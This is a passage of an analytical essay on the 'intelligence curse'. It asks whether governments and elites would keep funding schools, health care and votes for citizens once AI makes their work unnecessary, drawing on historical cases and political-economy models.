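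*The Intelligence Curse* predicts that companies selling to ordinary people will mostly fade away as their customers lose their income, and that much of the economy could eventually run without human consumers. For example, a mining company could sell metal to a robot maker, which sells robots to a builder of data centers, which sells computing to the mine. The owners might use this production to pursue more territory, more security or a colony on Mars. This is possible in principle, but companies that depend on ordinary shoppers won't disappear overnight. A sudden fall in spending would hurt many powerful businesses, giving them good reason to ask the government to give people money, as governments did in 2020.

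Companies' need for customers gives citizens some protection during the transition, mainly through politics. But it gives no single company a reason to keep its staff, and the protection weakens as sales shift to the rich, the state and other companies.

### Boycotts, and spending money that the government provides

Customers can pressure a seller by going elsewhere, but the seller may not control the policy they want changed. Black residents of Montgomery, Alabama, made up about three-quarters of the city's bus passengers when they began to boycott its segregated buses in December 1955. By April the bus company was losing money and the courts were turning against segregation, so the company was ready to stop enforcing it. The city government, which was losing much less money, went to court to make the company continue. Segregation on the buses lasted for more than a year after the boycott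 began, ending only after the Supreme Court ruled against it.

The difference between the seller and the government would matter even more if people lived on a basic income. Supermarkets would still compete for their money. But if people stopped shopping, the government would lose little besides some consumption tax, and it could stop paying them.

Recipients of government payments would have some indirect protection, because shops that depend on their money would want the payments to continue. American grocers lobby against cuts to food stamps for this reason. This lobbying didn't prevent a government shutdown from interrupting food stamps for about 42 million people in November 2025. Those recipients could hardly retaliate by buying less food, and had to rely on courts, charities and politicians.

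A payment could even strengthen people's leverage if it gave them enough to live on during a strike. But that works only if they still have jobs and the government can't cut off the money when they strike.

### Ranking groups by what their refusal would cost

One way to judge citizens' leverage in a particular country is to list the groups whose cooperation the government needs, then estimate how much the government would lose by waiting out each group's refusal and how much it would lose by breaking it. The smaller loss is the most the group can win. Past strikes, the time it takes to train replacements and the size of emergency stocks provide evidence for these estimates. Repeating them with the automation expected in the next few years shows which groups are about to lose their leverage.

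For an invented country, the costs to the government of a three-month refusal might look like this, in billions of dollars, if automation doesn't change the cost of breaking it:

| Group | Waiting it out now | Breaking it | Most it can win now | Waiting it out after automation | Most it can win after automation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Police and soldiers | 30 | 20 | 20 | 6 | 6 |
| Power-grid engineers | 15 | 9 | 9 | 8 | 8 |
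| Government office staff | 10 | 7 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| Nurses and care workers | 6 | 8 | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| Dockworkers | 8 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| People on a basic income who boycott shops | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

Automation makes a dock strike much easier to wait out, but dockworkers lose little leverage because the government could already break their strike easily. In the ranking by leverage, office staff fall from third place to fifth. Power-grid engineers rise to first even though they lose a little leverage, because police and soldiers lose much more.

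The figures for different groups can't simply be added. A strike by power-grid engineers would also close the ports, so a dock strike at the same time would do little extra damage. But if the police refused to break strikes, every other group's strike would be harder to stop.

A group must also be able and willing to act together to impose these costs. Nurses could do enormous harm by walking out, but many won't leave patients in danger, and governments know it. A group with a union, savings and a successful strike behind it should rank higher than these costs alone suggest.

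Finally, a group may use its leverage only for itself. The American dockworkers won better pay and protection for dockworkers, which cost far less than concessions to everyone would have. But the shipyard workers on strike in Gdańsk, Poland, in August 1980 demanded free trade unions for the whole country, and the government agreed. If only a few groups remain hard to replace, everyone else's position will depend partly on whether those groups make demands on their behalf.

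## Judging whether states will still pay for health and education

Governments pay for schools and clinics even when nobody is on strike for them. Whether they would keep paying once AI did most of the work depends on why they started, and scholars disagree about that. Some think governments started because employers wanted skilled workers. Others point to rulers' fear of rebellion, armies' need for fit and literate recruits, or the votes of people too poor to pay for schools themselves. A government can have all these motives at once, but automation would weaken some much more than others.

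### Skilled workers for factory owners

Galor and Moav (2006), in *Das Human-Kapital*, argue that European industrialists backed public schooling because it raised their own profits. Machines were more profitable when the people running them could read, calculate and arrive on time. Workers couldn't borrow to pay for school, and an employer who taught them might lose them to a competitor, so owners wanted the government to provide schooling. They wanted everyone to receive it because a person's first years of schooling add more skill than later ones.

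In their model, owners invest an amount B per worker and put a fraction τ of it into schools and the rest into machines. Output per worker is

A × [(1 − τ)B]^α × [h(τB)]^(1 − α),

where A is the level of technology, h is skill, which rises with spending on schools, and α is the share of income that goes to capital. Owners favor the τ that makes output largest. They want no public schools at all until B exceeds α ÷ ((1 − α)γ), where γ measures how much skill the first bit of spending adds.

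Galor and Moav weren't writing about AI, but the same formula covers a fall in the labor share. If γ is 1 and capital's share rises from 40% to 95%, the threshold for B rises from 0.67 to 19. An automated economy might have that much capital, so schools needn't disappear. But the best τ is always below the labor share, 1 − α, so the upper limit on the share of investment that owners would put into schooling would fall from 60% to 5%.

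England fits the theory fairly well. In 1841 only 4.9% of male workers had jobs that strictly required literacy. The share of children aged 5 to 14 in primary school rose from 11% in 1855 to 25% in 1870 and 74% in 1900. Parliament passed the main Education Act in 1870, 14 years before workers became the majority of voters in most industrial counties, so their votes can't easily explain the Act.

Galor and Moav also tested the theory on 455 members of parliament who could vote on the 1902 act that created state secondary schools. Members from counties with more skill-intensive industry were more likely to support it. Controlling for members' party reduces the estimate by almost 40% and leaves it only marginally significant. But this control may hide part of the effect, because those counties also elected fewer Liberals, most of whom opposed the act. A vote in 1902 is also weak evidence about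 why governments began funding schools decades earlier. Galor and Moav accept that early schooling served religion, social control and military efficiency. In the United States, 89% of white people could already read in 1870, before most employers needed them to.

### Obedient subjects

Many governments took an interest in schools long before they had factory owners or voters to satisfy. *The Non-Democratic Roots of Mass Education* (Paglayan, 2021) uses data on 109 countries over 200 years. In Europe and Latin America, central governments began intervening in primary education an average of 107 years before their countries became democracies. Across the wider sample, more than two-thirds of children were in primary school a decade before democratization.

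Prussia made rural schooling compulsory in 1763, when it had little industry. England industrialized first but lagged behind in schooling. Prussia's king, Frederick II, worried that peasant children who learned too much would leave for the cities, and he wanted schools to keep them honest and content where they were.

Paglayan (2022), in *Education or Indoctrination*, proposes that rulers frightened by uprisings turned to schools to raise children who would accept authority. Across 40 European and Latin American countries, civil war raised primary enrollment by 11.2 percentage points in the long run, from a prewar level of about 20%. After Chile's civil war of 1859, the government concentrated new schooling in the provinces that had rebelled. This could have been a concession to the rebels, but politicians at the time argued for it mainly as a way to improve the morals of the poor.

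The finding counts against the view that states educate people mainly because they need their work, though politicians' speeches may not reveal all their motives, and civil wars change much else about a country. Kulveit and colleagues cite the 2022 article as support for the idea that public education grew out of states' dependence on citizens, but the article gives more weight to rulers' fear of citizens.

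A state that wants obedience may also fill classrooms without teaching much. Paglayan finds almost no correlation across countries (0.07) between how many years young people spend in school and how many students reach a satisfactory level in mathematics.

### Fit and literate soldiers

After Prussia defeated France in 1870, many in the French elite credited the victory to Prussia's schools and universities. France made public primary schooling free in 1881 and compulsory in 1882, and the new lessons taught children that their first duty was to defend their country. Japan's leaders feared Western colonization and made elementary school compulsory in 1872. Enrollment rose from 28% in 1873 to 98% in 1910.

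Aghion, Jaravel and colleagues (2014), in *Education and Military Rivalry*, looked for this pattern in 137 countries between 1830 and 2001. When a country had a military rival, its primary enrollment was about a tenth of a standard deviation higher, after controlling for the country's permanent features and worldwide trends. The difference is modest, and the evidence is fragile because most of the estimates lose statistical significance once the margins of error account for the dependence between successive years in the same country. In the 2014 draft, the researchers suggest that rivalry causes schooling, while in the version published under the same title in 2019, they report an association.

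Conscription gave governments a reason to care about health too. In 1912, 70% of Austria-Hungary's recruits failed their first medical examination. ScienceNordic's *Warfare spurred on the welfare state in the 20th century* reports that worries about recruits' fitness inspired early labor protection and social insurance in Austria, and that Japan set up a health ministry in 1938 after heavy lobbying by the army and navy.

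The same article describes an attempt by Herbert Obinger and Carina Schmitt to measure how the Second World War affected social spending. They scored countries on the war's intensity, using its length, casualties, economic damage and whether fighting took place at home. Each extra point was associated with additional social spending of 1.14% of GDP, compared with average total social spending of 8.5% in the early 1950s. The difference disappeared after about 25 years. This doesn't isolate the effect of needing soldiers, because the war also left widows, orphans and disabled veterans to support. After the First World War, Germany's Weimar Republic spent as much as a fifth of its budget on veterans, most of whom would never fight again.

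The military motive for spending on health and education may have been fading for decades. *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army* (2014), which covers 13 great powers from 1600 to 2000, finds that railroads made mass armies possible in the nineteenth century and that precise long-range weapons made them less desirable in the late twentieth. Britain called up its last conscripts in 1960, and the United States ended its draft in 1973. Both governments now spend a much larger share of national income on health than they did then. A government can evidently keep spending on its people after it stops needing them as soldiers, at least if it still needs their taxes and votes.

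### Poorer voters

Paglayan finds that democratization had little or no effect on primary enrollment on average. In three-quarters of the countries that became democracies, most people already had access to primary school. Those countries expanded secondary schooling instead, even though a sizable minority still had no primary school. Democracy did expand primary schooling where most people lacked it. This suggests that elected politicians respond to the majority, so they may do little for a minority that AI puts out of work first.

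The best evidence that votes affect health care comes from Brazil, where voters used to write their choices on paper ballots and many less educated people spoiled theirs by mistake. Electronic voting made it much easier to cast a valid vote. Fujiwara (2015), in *Voting Technology, Political Responsiveness, and Infant Health*, used its phased introduction to show that state spending shifted toward health care. Less educated mothers made more prenatal visits and had fewer underweight babies. Oxfam's *How introducing electronic votes in Brazil saved lives and increased health spending* (2017) reports that health spending rose by a third.

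The voting machines gave these Brazilians more voting power without making them more useful as workers, taxpayers or soldiers, so the study comes unusually close to separating the power of votes from a state's other reasons to care about people. But it can't show whether politicians would respond as much to voters whose work nobody needed. In a comparison of many countries, however, Ross found no evidence that democracy reduces child mortality after allowing for countries' permanent features and worldwide trends.

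### What each motive predicts after automation

| Why the state pays | Schools if AI does most work | Health care if AI does most work |
|---|---|---|
| Skilled workers | Funding shrinks with the labor share | Working-age people lose most |
| Obedience | Funding lasts while rulers fear unrest, but pupils may learn little | Funding lasts where cuts would cause unrest |
| Soldiers | Funding shrinks as machines replace recruits | Funding shrinks for the young and fit |
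| Votes | Funding lasts if voters still value school | Funding lasts, and may grow |

Voters may value school less if it no longer leads to a job. In a Brazilian survey experiment that Paglayan cites, poor voters preferred cash payments to spending on education because they had more urgent needs. A democracy that does exactly what voters want might therefore move money from schools to a basic income. Health care seems safer, since people want it whether or not they work, and rich democracies already spend heavily on the health of pensioners.

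A government weighs the combined benefits of schools against their cost, so it can lose interest in funding them even if some of its reasons are as strong as ever. Suppose schools cost $10 billion a year and the government values them at $7 billion for taxes and output, $3 billion for public order, $2 billion for better soldiers and $4 billion for votes. The total is $16 billion, so it pays. If automation reduces the value for taxes and output to $1 billion and the value for soldiers to zero, the total falls to $8 billion, which is less than the schools cost.

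AI tutors might save the schools by cutting their cost to $6 billion. In a dictatorship, where schooling wins the government no votes, its total benefit to the government would be only $4 billion. The government could close the schools or run much cheaper ones that taught little besides loyalty. Surveillance might also keep order for less money than any school could.

Oil-funded states offer a rough check on these predictions. Oman built schools after a revolt, while Equatorial Guinea had no revolt and neglected its people. This fits the explanation based on unrest. Drago and Laine note in *The Intelligence Curse* that Saudi Arabia has tried to reform its treatment of women while moving its economy away from oil. That looks more like the result of a state starting to need more workers, though the reforms had other motives too.

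### Whether competition between states still protects people

Competition with other countries once gave even callous rulers a reason to look after people. At the Paris Exhibition of 1867, Britain led in only 10 of 90 classes of manufactures, and jurors blamed its lack of industrial education. W. E. Forster told parliament that Britain's workers would lose to foreign competitors if they stayed unskilled.

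But a threatened government has reason to cut schools if another billion dollars of computing, electricity or drones would add more to its power than another billion of schooling. Aghion and colleagues found that, among countries facing similar threats, higher military spending was associated with lower primary enrollment. Rivalry between states still seems to have favored schooling overall, because armies and factories needed educated people. Without that need, the main effect of rivalry on schools would be competition for money. Kulveit and colleagues add that rivalry will push states to hand more of their defense, economic planning and administration to AI, which would make people unnecessary sooner.

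An arms race doesn't necessarily cut into health spending, however. ScienceNordic reports little evidence that Western countries traded social spending for military spending in the long run, during the Cold War or since. They mostly paid for both as public spending grew. But their voters wanted pensions and hospitals, so this record is weaker evidence about states that can ignore their voters.

Countries may also compete in ways that still favor people, such as searching for talent. A country that needs only a few thousand exceptional scientists has reason to teach every child, because it doesn't know in advance which ones will become those scientists. Victorian manufacturers similarly argued that universal schooling would help them find good foremen. This reason to educate everyone lasts only while the best people can do something AI can't. Even then, a rich country can recruit people educated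 elsewhere. The search for talent also gives a country no reason to treat a 50-year-old's heart disease.

Governments also compete for legitimacy. During the Cold War, each side wanted to show that its system served ordinary people better, and American education officials who visited the Soviet Union in the 1950s came home impressed by its mass schooling. A government that wants allies abroad and loyalty at home may still want good schools and hospitals to point to. But a few showpieces could be enough if neither foreigners nor its own citizens could see the rest.

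Internal stability is a more convincing reason for competing states to keep paying for health and education, because people don't have to be productive to cause trouble. In the First World War, even the authoritarian governments of Germany and Austria recognized trade unions to prevent unrest at home. Discontent is more dangerous when a rival state can spread propaganda or fund an opposition, so a threatened government has reason to reduce it. But the government could suppress discontent instead, and AI may make that cheaper. Competition therefore seems likely to protect mainly the people who can still disrupt the state.

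Military competition still creates demand for soldiers. Ukraine uses drones on an enormous scale, but in 2024 it lowered the minimum age for conscription from 27 to 25 because it was short of troops. Denmark extended conscription to women in 2025. In parts of Europe, governments' military reason to care about young people's health may grow stronger before it fades.

### Early signs in budgets and policy

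There is no clear sign in 2025 or 2026 that a government has cut health or education because AI has made its people less necessary. Some governments have made cuts for other stated reasons, and some have expanded services.

The largest cut is in the United States, where a 2025 law reduces projected federal spending on Medicaid, the health program for people with low incomes, by more than $900 billion over ten years. The law's supporters wanted to limit the program's cost and help pay for tax cuts. It also requires many adults to work, study or volunteer for 80 hours a month to keep their coverage. If AI made jobs scarce, some of them could lose coverage under this rule even if no politician decided to abandon them.

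American policy gives mixed evidence about whether the federal government will keep supporting schools. In March 2025 President Trump ordered the education secretary to begin closing the federal Department of Education, arguing that states should run schools. State and local governments already pay around 90% of the cost. A month later he ordered new efforts to teach pupils about AI and train their teachers to use it, partly to keep the American workforce competitive. This is the old argument that governments should support education because the economy needs skilled workers, a need that AI may end.

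In 2025, China's government, worried about falling birth rates, made the last year of public preschool free and began paying families 3,600 yuan ($500) a year for each child under three. A state that expected to have no use for people would have little economic reason to spend money on raising the birth rate.

European governments face more direct pressure to choose between defense and other spending. In June 2025 NATO members agreed to raise defense and related spending to 5% of GDP by 2035, and some will struggle to do this without making cuts elsewhere. But they are responding mainly to Russia, so cuts to hospital funding would be poor evidence of an intelligence curse.

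Evidence would be stronger if a government with rising revenue cut schooling or health care for working-age people soon after AI had reduced hiring, while protecting services for soldiers or for the voters it feared most. Cuts during a budget crisis would be much weaker evidence, because governments short of money also cut services for people they need.

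## Judging how much votes, law and elite values protect citizens

Most pensioners have stopped working, yet rich democracies spend more on them than on almost any other group. Pensioners can vote, and in most countries they vote more reliably than young people. If AI put everyone else out of work, citizens of a democracy might end up in the position pensioners are in now. They would keep their votes, courts would still enforce their rights, and most politicians would still think it wrong to abandon them. This is probably the best objection to the intelligence curse.

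Pensioners are an imperfect test, because many own homes and shares, and workers who expect to retire have their own reasons to protect pensions. But the objection also has a good deal of historical support.

### How safe rich democracies have been

*Modernization* (Przeworski and Limongi, 1997) covers 135 countries between about 1950 and 1990. No democracy fell where income per person was above $6,055 (in 1985 dollars, adjusted for local prices), the level in Argentina in 1975. Thirty-two democracies spent a combined 736 years above that level. Of 69 poorer democracies, 39 fell. This rules out a high risk of collapse for rich democracies, but not a modest one. If each had a 0.4% chance of collapsing every year, the chance of no collapse in those 736 years would still be 5%, and each democracy's risk over two decades would be about 8%.

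Brownlee and Miao (2022), in *Why Democracies Survive*, extended the record to 1920–2019. They estimate that a typical democracy with a GDP per person of $5,000 has a 60% chance of surviving for 20 years, rising to 75% at $10,000 and 97% at $20,000. The main exception is Turkey, whose elected president dismantled its democracy although it was about 70% richer than Argentina had been in 1975. According to the political science site Good Authority, no democracy has failed with an income per person above $22,000, or after surviving for 65 years.

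Rich democracies can weaken without collapsing. Dean (2024), in *Democratic decline is a global phenomenon, even in wealthy nations*, reports that researchers found episodes of decline in nearly 40 countries since 1990, half of them above the income level once thought safe. Nord, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Democracy Report 2026*, no longer class the United States as a liberal democracy, meaning one with strong checks on the government as well as fair elections. Their score for Congress's ability to restrain the president fell by a third in 2025, while their scores for elections stayed stable. Wealth seems to protect elections better than the institutions that restrain a government between elections.

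Researchers disagree about what else protects a democracy. In the ECPS interview *Professor Stokes*, the political scientist Susan Stokes says that inequality is the best predictor of decline and that older democracies are no safer than young ones. Treisman (2021), in *Is democracy in danger?*, finds that age does protect democracies and that inequality makes no clear difference. Both may be right, because Stokes studies decline while Treisman studies collapse.

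The most important question for AI is why wealth protects democracy. Przeworski and Limongi suggest that comfortable people gain less from seizing everything, and that a fight over power destroys more in a rich country. That could remain true after automation if citizens still had a good income. *Backsliding and Democratic Resilience* (Kaufman 2025) describes another explanation, from the political scientists Steven Levitsky and Lucan Way. As economies develop, money and organization spread to companies, workers and a large middle class, which makes it hard for any leader to monopolize power. Levitsky and Way exclude rich oil states from this explanation because wealth stays concentrated there.

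If Levitsky and Way are right, a country could grow rich from AI without becoming any safer. There is little historical evidence about such a country, because Przeworski and Limongi left out states that got at least half their income from oil, and Brownlee and Miao counted only wealth that didn't come from rents. Some studies that compare each country with itself over time find no link between income and democracy, so older differences between countries may explain the apparent effect of wealth.

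### Rights won with little economic leverage

Przeworski's *Conquered or Granted?* (2009) examines extensions of the vote around the world since representative institutions began. It finds that poorer men mostly got the vote in response to threats of revolution, whereas women got it because parties thought this would help them win elections. Women's work mattered to every economy, but the parties were competing for their votes. The women's case is encouraging for people without jobs, because a party can gain as much from their votes as from anyone else's.

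Prisoners are a harder test, since they have about as little leverage as anyone in a democracy. In 2002, Canada's Supreme Court ruled that all prisoners could vote, and the government let them. In 2005, the European Court of Human Rights ruled against Britain's blanket ban on voting by convicted prisoners. British governments resisted for 12 years, with strong support in Parliament, then settled the matter with a change that affected about 100 prisoners at a time. Courts can protect people who have nothing to withhold, but only if the government is willing to obey, and British ministers faced few consequences for ignoring this ruling.

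### The vote as a promise that elites cannot easily break

Elites had good reason not to give poor people the vote, since the poor could use it to tax them. *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2000) argues that elites extended the vote to prevent revolution, and explains why paying people off wasn't enough.

Suppose that poor citizens can threaten a revolt only in occasional years, and that a revolt would be worth 50 to them after all the damage. The elite can transfer at most 10 a year, and everyone values next year's income at 90% of this year's. In a threatening year the elite offers 10. But the poor know that the payments will stop when the danger passes and resume only if it returns. If each later year has a chance q of being threatening, the offer is worth

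10 + 90q.

If threats occur in one year out of ten, that comes to 19, so the poor would rather revolt. The elite can't prevent this by promising to keep paying, because nobody would believe it. The vote solves the problem by letting the poor majority set taxes every year, which is worth 100 to them. The elite accepts the permanent cost because it would lose everything in a revolution.

Oddly, people who can threaten revolt more often are less likely to get the vote. With threats in half of all years, the temporary payments are worth 55, so the elite can keep power and pay up when it has to. Acemoglu and Robinson think this may explain why nineteenth-century Germany, with its strong socialist party, built a welfare state. (German men could already vote for a national parliament, but it didn't choose the government.)

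The best statistical support comes from *Workers of the World, Unite!* (Aidt and Jensen, 2014), which studied Europe from 1820 to 1938. Aidt and Jensen reasoned that a revolution in one country would make rulers nearby more afraid of their own people. One extra revolutionary event was associated with a 2-percentage-point increase in the share of men who could vote in neighboring countries, and with 75% higher odds of a suffrage reform. For example, a 4% chance of reform in a given year would rise to about 7%.

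Revolutions can spread democratic ideals as well as fear, so this doesn't prove that fear was the reason. Aidt and Jensen controlled for many other influences, including education, inequality and war. They calculate that unmeasured influences would have to be at least 2.5 times as strong as the measured ones to explain the whole result. Democratic Audit's *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation* reports a similar link in sub-Saharan Africa between 1990 and 2007.

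### What keeps the vote in place after the threat has gone

In their 2000 model, Acemoglu and Robinson assume that nobody can take the vote away once it has been granted, because it is hard to exclude people who already have voting rights and political parties. In their 2006 book, they drop this assumption and argue that democracy becomes secure when elites have no strong incentive to overthrow it. Whether AI would give elites such an incentive depends on what they would gain and lose by overthrowing democracy.

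Aidt and Jensen give a simple version of this comparison. In their model, an elite that fears a revolt prefers extending the vote to repression if

cost of repression > yearly loss from democracy ÷ (1 − β),

where β is how much the elite values next year's income relative to this year's. If democracy costs the elite 10 a year and β is 0.9, the right-hand side is 100, so the elite extends the vote only if repression would cost more than that.

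An elite deciding whether to abolish elections faces much the same choice. AI could make abolition more tempting in two ways. Surveillance and automated security forces could reduce the cost of repression, for example from 150 to 60. And if most people lived on transfers paid for by the owners of AI, democracy might cost those owners 30 a year instead of 10, so abolishing it would be worth 300. Today, citizens' usefulness helps protect their votes because strikes and disobedient soldiers add to the cost of repression.

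The American South shows how quickly people can lose the vote when taking it away carries little risk. After the Civil War, black men voted in large numbers under the protection of federal troops. After the troops withdrew in 1877, white Southerners used violence, poll taxes and literacy tests to stop black men from voting. The number of registered black voters in Louisiana fell from about 130,000 in 1896 to about 1,300 in 1904. The constitutional amendment that protected their right to vote was in force throughout, and Southern landowners still depended on their labor. But nobody with enough power was willing to enforce the law any longer, and most Southern black citizens could not vote again until the federal government stepped in during the 1960s.

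Acemoglu has since applied a similar worry to AI, warning in an interview that if it destroys jobs and increases inequality, "U.S. democracy is not going to survive" (Angelo 2026, *The Nobel laureate who cowrote 'Why Nations Fail'*). Adam Thierer, of the think tank R Street Institute, replied that new technology creates better jobs. That is a reason to doubt that work will disappear, but it doesn't show that democracy would survive if it did.

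### When elites gain by sharing the vote

In *Why Did the Elites Extend the Suffrage?* (2004), the economists Alessandro Lizzeri and Nicola Persico argue that elites could want more voters even if they did not fear revolution. Politicians win a small electorate by handing out favors, but as the electorate grows, those favors are spread too thinly, so politicians have to offer services that benefit everyone.

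Suppose a town has a budget of 100 and many residents, but only 100 of them can vote. Sewers would use up the whole budget and be worth 1.5 to every resident. A party that promises sewers will lose to one that promises to split the money among 51 voters, who would get almost 2 each. Since nobody knows who will be among the 51, each voter can expect an average of 1. If 1,000 residents can vote, splitting the budget among a bare majority gives them only about 0.2 each, so the party promising sewers wins. The original 100 voters are then better off, because they each get 1.5 instead of an average of 1.

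This fits nineteenth-century Britain, where growing cities badly needed clean water and sewers, and where local spending on public health rose after more people gained the vote. Rivalry between parties mattered too. In 1867 a minority Conservative government roughly doubled the electorate, partly to outmaneuver the Liberals. But crowds demanding the vote had torn down the railings of London's Hyde Park the year before, so this reform is consistent with both explanations.

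Lizzeri and Persico's account is more hopeful than Acemoglu and Robinson's because it doesn't require voters to have jobs. But it does require elites to benefit from the same services as everyone else, as rich Victorians did because they could catch cholera from their neighbors. AI owners with private medicine, power and security would gain much less from public services, and they would gain nothing directly from a basic income funded by their taxes.

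### Whether rivals would still compete to serve people without jobs

Competition between powerful people often helps weaker ones, but usually because the weaker ones have something to offer. Thompson (2026), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, models AIs that are far stronger than people and want to take what people produce. If people can move from one AI to another, each AI takes less, because people who leave take their future output with them. The same reasoning applies to human rulers, but it gives them no reason to compete for citizens who produce nothing.

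Parties have a reason to compete for the votes of citizens whose labor is no longer needed. If most voters lived on transfers, they would have a strong common interest in voting together, and a party that neglected all of them would have trouble winning a fair election. But a party needs only a majority, so it could still win by promising more to some recipients and cutting off others, such as recent immigrants. Parties also need money, and more of it would come from the owners of AI.

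Companies are divided in politics. In 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports AI regulation, while investors and executives elsewhere in the industry funded a rival group, Leading the Future. Such divisions give voters more choice, since each side needs candidates who can win. But neither side necessarily wants to share wealth or power with the public. If both sides opposed higher taxes on AI companies, their rivalry wouldn't help people who depended on those taxes.

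Officials also have their own interests. A health minister with a large budget will defend it, and so will the doctors and managers it pays for, although automation would leave fewer of them. In an autocracy, officials compete to please whoever promotes them. China's provincial leaders seem to have won promotion partly by delivering economic growth, which for decades meant helping businesses employ people. If growth came from data centers instead, officials would compete for promotion by finding land and electricity.

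### Whether the values of elites can hold them back

Values have sometimes prevailed over economic interests. Britain abolished its slave trade in 1807, when its slave colonies were still profitable, and its navy spent decades suppressing other countries' slave trading, at considerable expense and loss of life. In 1833, Parliament voted to end slavery in most of the empire. It gave the enslaved people nothing but agreed to pay slaveholders £20 million, about 40% of the government's annual spending.

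Elite morality was only one cause of abolition. Hundreds of thousands of ordinary people signed petitions, and a large revolt in Jamaica had just shown how dangerous slavery had become. Still, abolition is hard to explain without the belief that slavery was wrong, and few British campaigners had anything to gain.

Evidence that values keep democracies alive is weaker. Treisman reexamined a study of Latin America that had linked democratic collapse to leaders who held extreme views or didn't value democracy. The link with leaders' commitment to democracy disappeared when Argentina and Uruguay were excluded. In those two countries, the leaders who mattered most were generals who wanted dictatorship. Treisman also found no sign that falling public support for democracy had weakened Western liberal democracies. But elite values are very hard to measure, so this is more a lack of evidence than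 evidence that they don't matter.

If AI left fewer people in a position to refuse orders, elite values could matter more, because citizens might depend on the consciences of a few hundred ministers, executives and commanders. Those values might not last, because today's leaders grew up in societies where almost everyone's work matters, and it is unclear whether future leaders raised without that experience would feel the same obligations.

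### How far policy follows ordinary voters

The right to vote doesn't guarantee influence. In *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), the political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page compared opinion polls with what the US government did on 1,779 proposed policy changes between 1981 and 2002. For each proposal, they estimated the views of people in the middle of the income distribution and at the 90th percentile, and recorded which interest groups were for or against it. They checked whether the government made the change within four years.

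When Gilens and Page considered the influence of middle-income Americans, affluent Americans and interest groups together, they found that the views of middle-income people had almost no independent effect on policy, while the other two groups had substantial influence. If this finding is right, votes alone gave most Americans little control over policy even when the economy needed their work.

Critics point out that the middle class and the rich usually want the same things, which makes it hard to separate their influence. Branham, Soroka and Wlezien (2017), in *When Do the Rich Win?*, found that the two groups agreed on about 90% of the questions. On the 185 questions where they disagreed, the rich got their way 53% of the time and the middle class 47%. That is nearly even, though the rich are a much smaller group. The results cover only policies that pollsters asked about, so they miss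 issues that never got onto the agenda.

The critics' finding is less reassuring about a future with AI than about the past. Ordinary Americans may have got much of what they wanted because richer people wanted it too. Both groups mostly live on wages, send their children to school and worry about losing their jobs. If richer people lived on profits from AI and ordinary people lived on transfers, they would probably disagree much more often, especially about taxes, and it would matter a great deal whether voters could win those disagreements.

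### Whether AI could make voters stronger

AI might also make votes more effective. In the blog post *AI and democracy*, the economist Lionel Page (2026) argues that people could use AI to check politicians' claims and see how they use public money, tasks that used to take time and expertise. In Brazil, activists launched a project in 2016 that uses software called Rosie to find suspicious expense claims by members of congress and publishes the results. Page also cites an experiment with about 3,000 people in which using AI to research political questions improved their knowledge. But an ordinary internet search produced similar gains, so the experiment is weak evidence that AI will make voters much better informed than they already could be.

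Citizens could also use AI to make laws themselves. The political scientist David Altman argues in *The AI Democracy Dilemma* (2026) that AI will make it cheaper to draft a proposal, gather signatures and force a referendum. In places that allow this, people without jobs could bypass parties that ignored them. Altman worries that the same tools will flood campaigns with fake supporters and leave too little time for debate. Wealthy groups can also use these tools, and can afford to run more campaigns.

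Governments can also use AI to watch citizens, and Page cites research finding that local unrest in China increased the government's demand for facial recognition technology. Better information about politicians helps citizens only if they can act on it, by voting someone out or persuading a court to intervene. A useful test of tools like Rosie would be whether the politicians they expose are more likely to repay the money or lose their seats.

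## Estimating who loses leverage first and how fast

AI will make some people's work unnecessary sooner than others', and some workers will gain leverage before they lose it. Suppose a benefits agency employs 900 clerks to process claims and 10 engineers to run its computers. If the engineers strike today, the clerks can still pay most people by hand, so only 20% of payments stop. Once AI does the clerks' work, the same strike stops every payment. Each engineer has become much harder to do without, but the number of people who can disrupt payments has fallen from 910 to 10. The government can also buy off 10 people more easily than 910. With $5 million a year, it could give each engineer a $500,000 raise, or each of the 910 employees about $5,500.

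The engineers' advantage may not last. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, a chapter for the National Bureau of Economic Research, models workers who can each do several tasks. Those whose tasks AI can't yet do earn a premium because other work can't proceed without them. When AI takes over the last of these tasks, the premium disappears. If a shortage of computing power limits automation, pay adjusts gradually. If nobody yet knows how to automate the task, pay can drop suddenly when somebody finds out, which would leave a union little time to bargain.

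The people who gain may also be a minority. *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* (Bayraktar, 2026) includes a pessimistic scenario in which automation cuts the paid work of each low-skilled worker by about 80% and raises that of each high-skilled worker by about 19%. Only 31% of households are high-skilled. Bayraktar chose these effects as a stress test, and finds that current US data lie near the boundary between this scenario and one in which automation raises consumption.

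### Why rulers who need fewer supporters provide less

A ruler who depends on a few engineers and commanders has less reason to please the public. Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues developed this idea into selectorate theory in *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003). The selectorate is everyone with a formal role in choosing the leader, and the winning coalition is the part of it whose support the leader needs to stay in power.

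A leader can reward the coalition with cash and favors, or with public services that everyone can use. If a service costs C and is worth v to each of W supporters, the service is the cheaper reward when

C < v × W.

Suppose clinics cost $100 million a year and are worth $50 to each supporter. A leader who needs 5 million supporters would have to hand out $250 million in cash to please them as much, so the clinics are cheaper. If automating the army and the civil service reduces the number of supporters needed to 100,000, cash costs only $5 million and the leader no longer has a political reason to fund the clinics.

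The leader can also keep the remaining supporters with smaller rewards. If a leader needs 100,000 people out of a selectorate of 5 million, someone who helps a rival take power has only about a 2% chance of a place in the rival's coalition, so most would rather stay loyal, even for a modest reward.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues found that governments with larger coalitions provide more public goods. But they estimated coalition size partly from features of democracy, and in 2008 Kevin Clarke and Randall Stone showed that much of the evidence weakened when they adjusted properly for democracy itself. The theory also fits Oman poorly, where a sultan with a small coalition built schools and clinics because he feared a revolt.

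Selectorate theory suggests that citizens of autocracies would lose services first. In a democracy, a leader needs the support of roughly half the voters, whether or not they have jobs, and automation lowers that share only if it helps the government rig or ignore elections.

### Whether people who pay little tax lose their say

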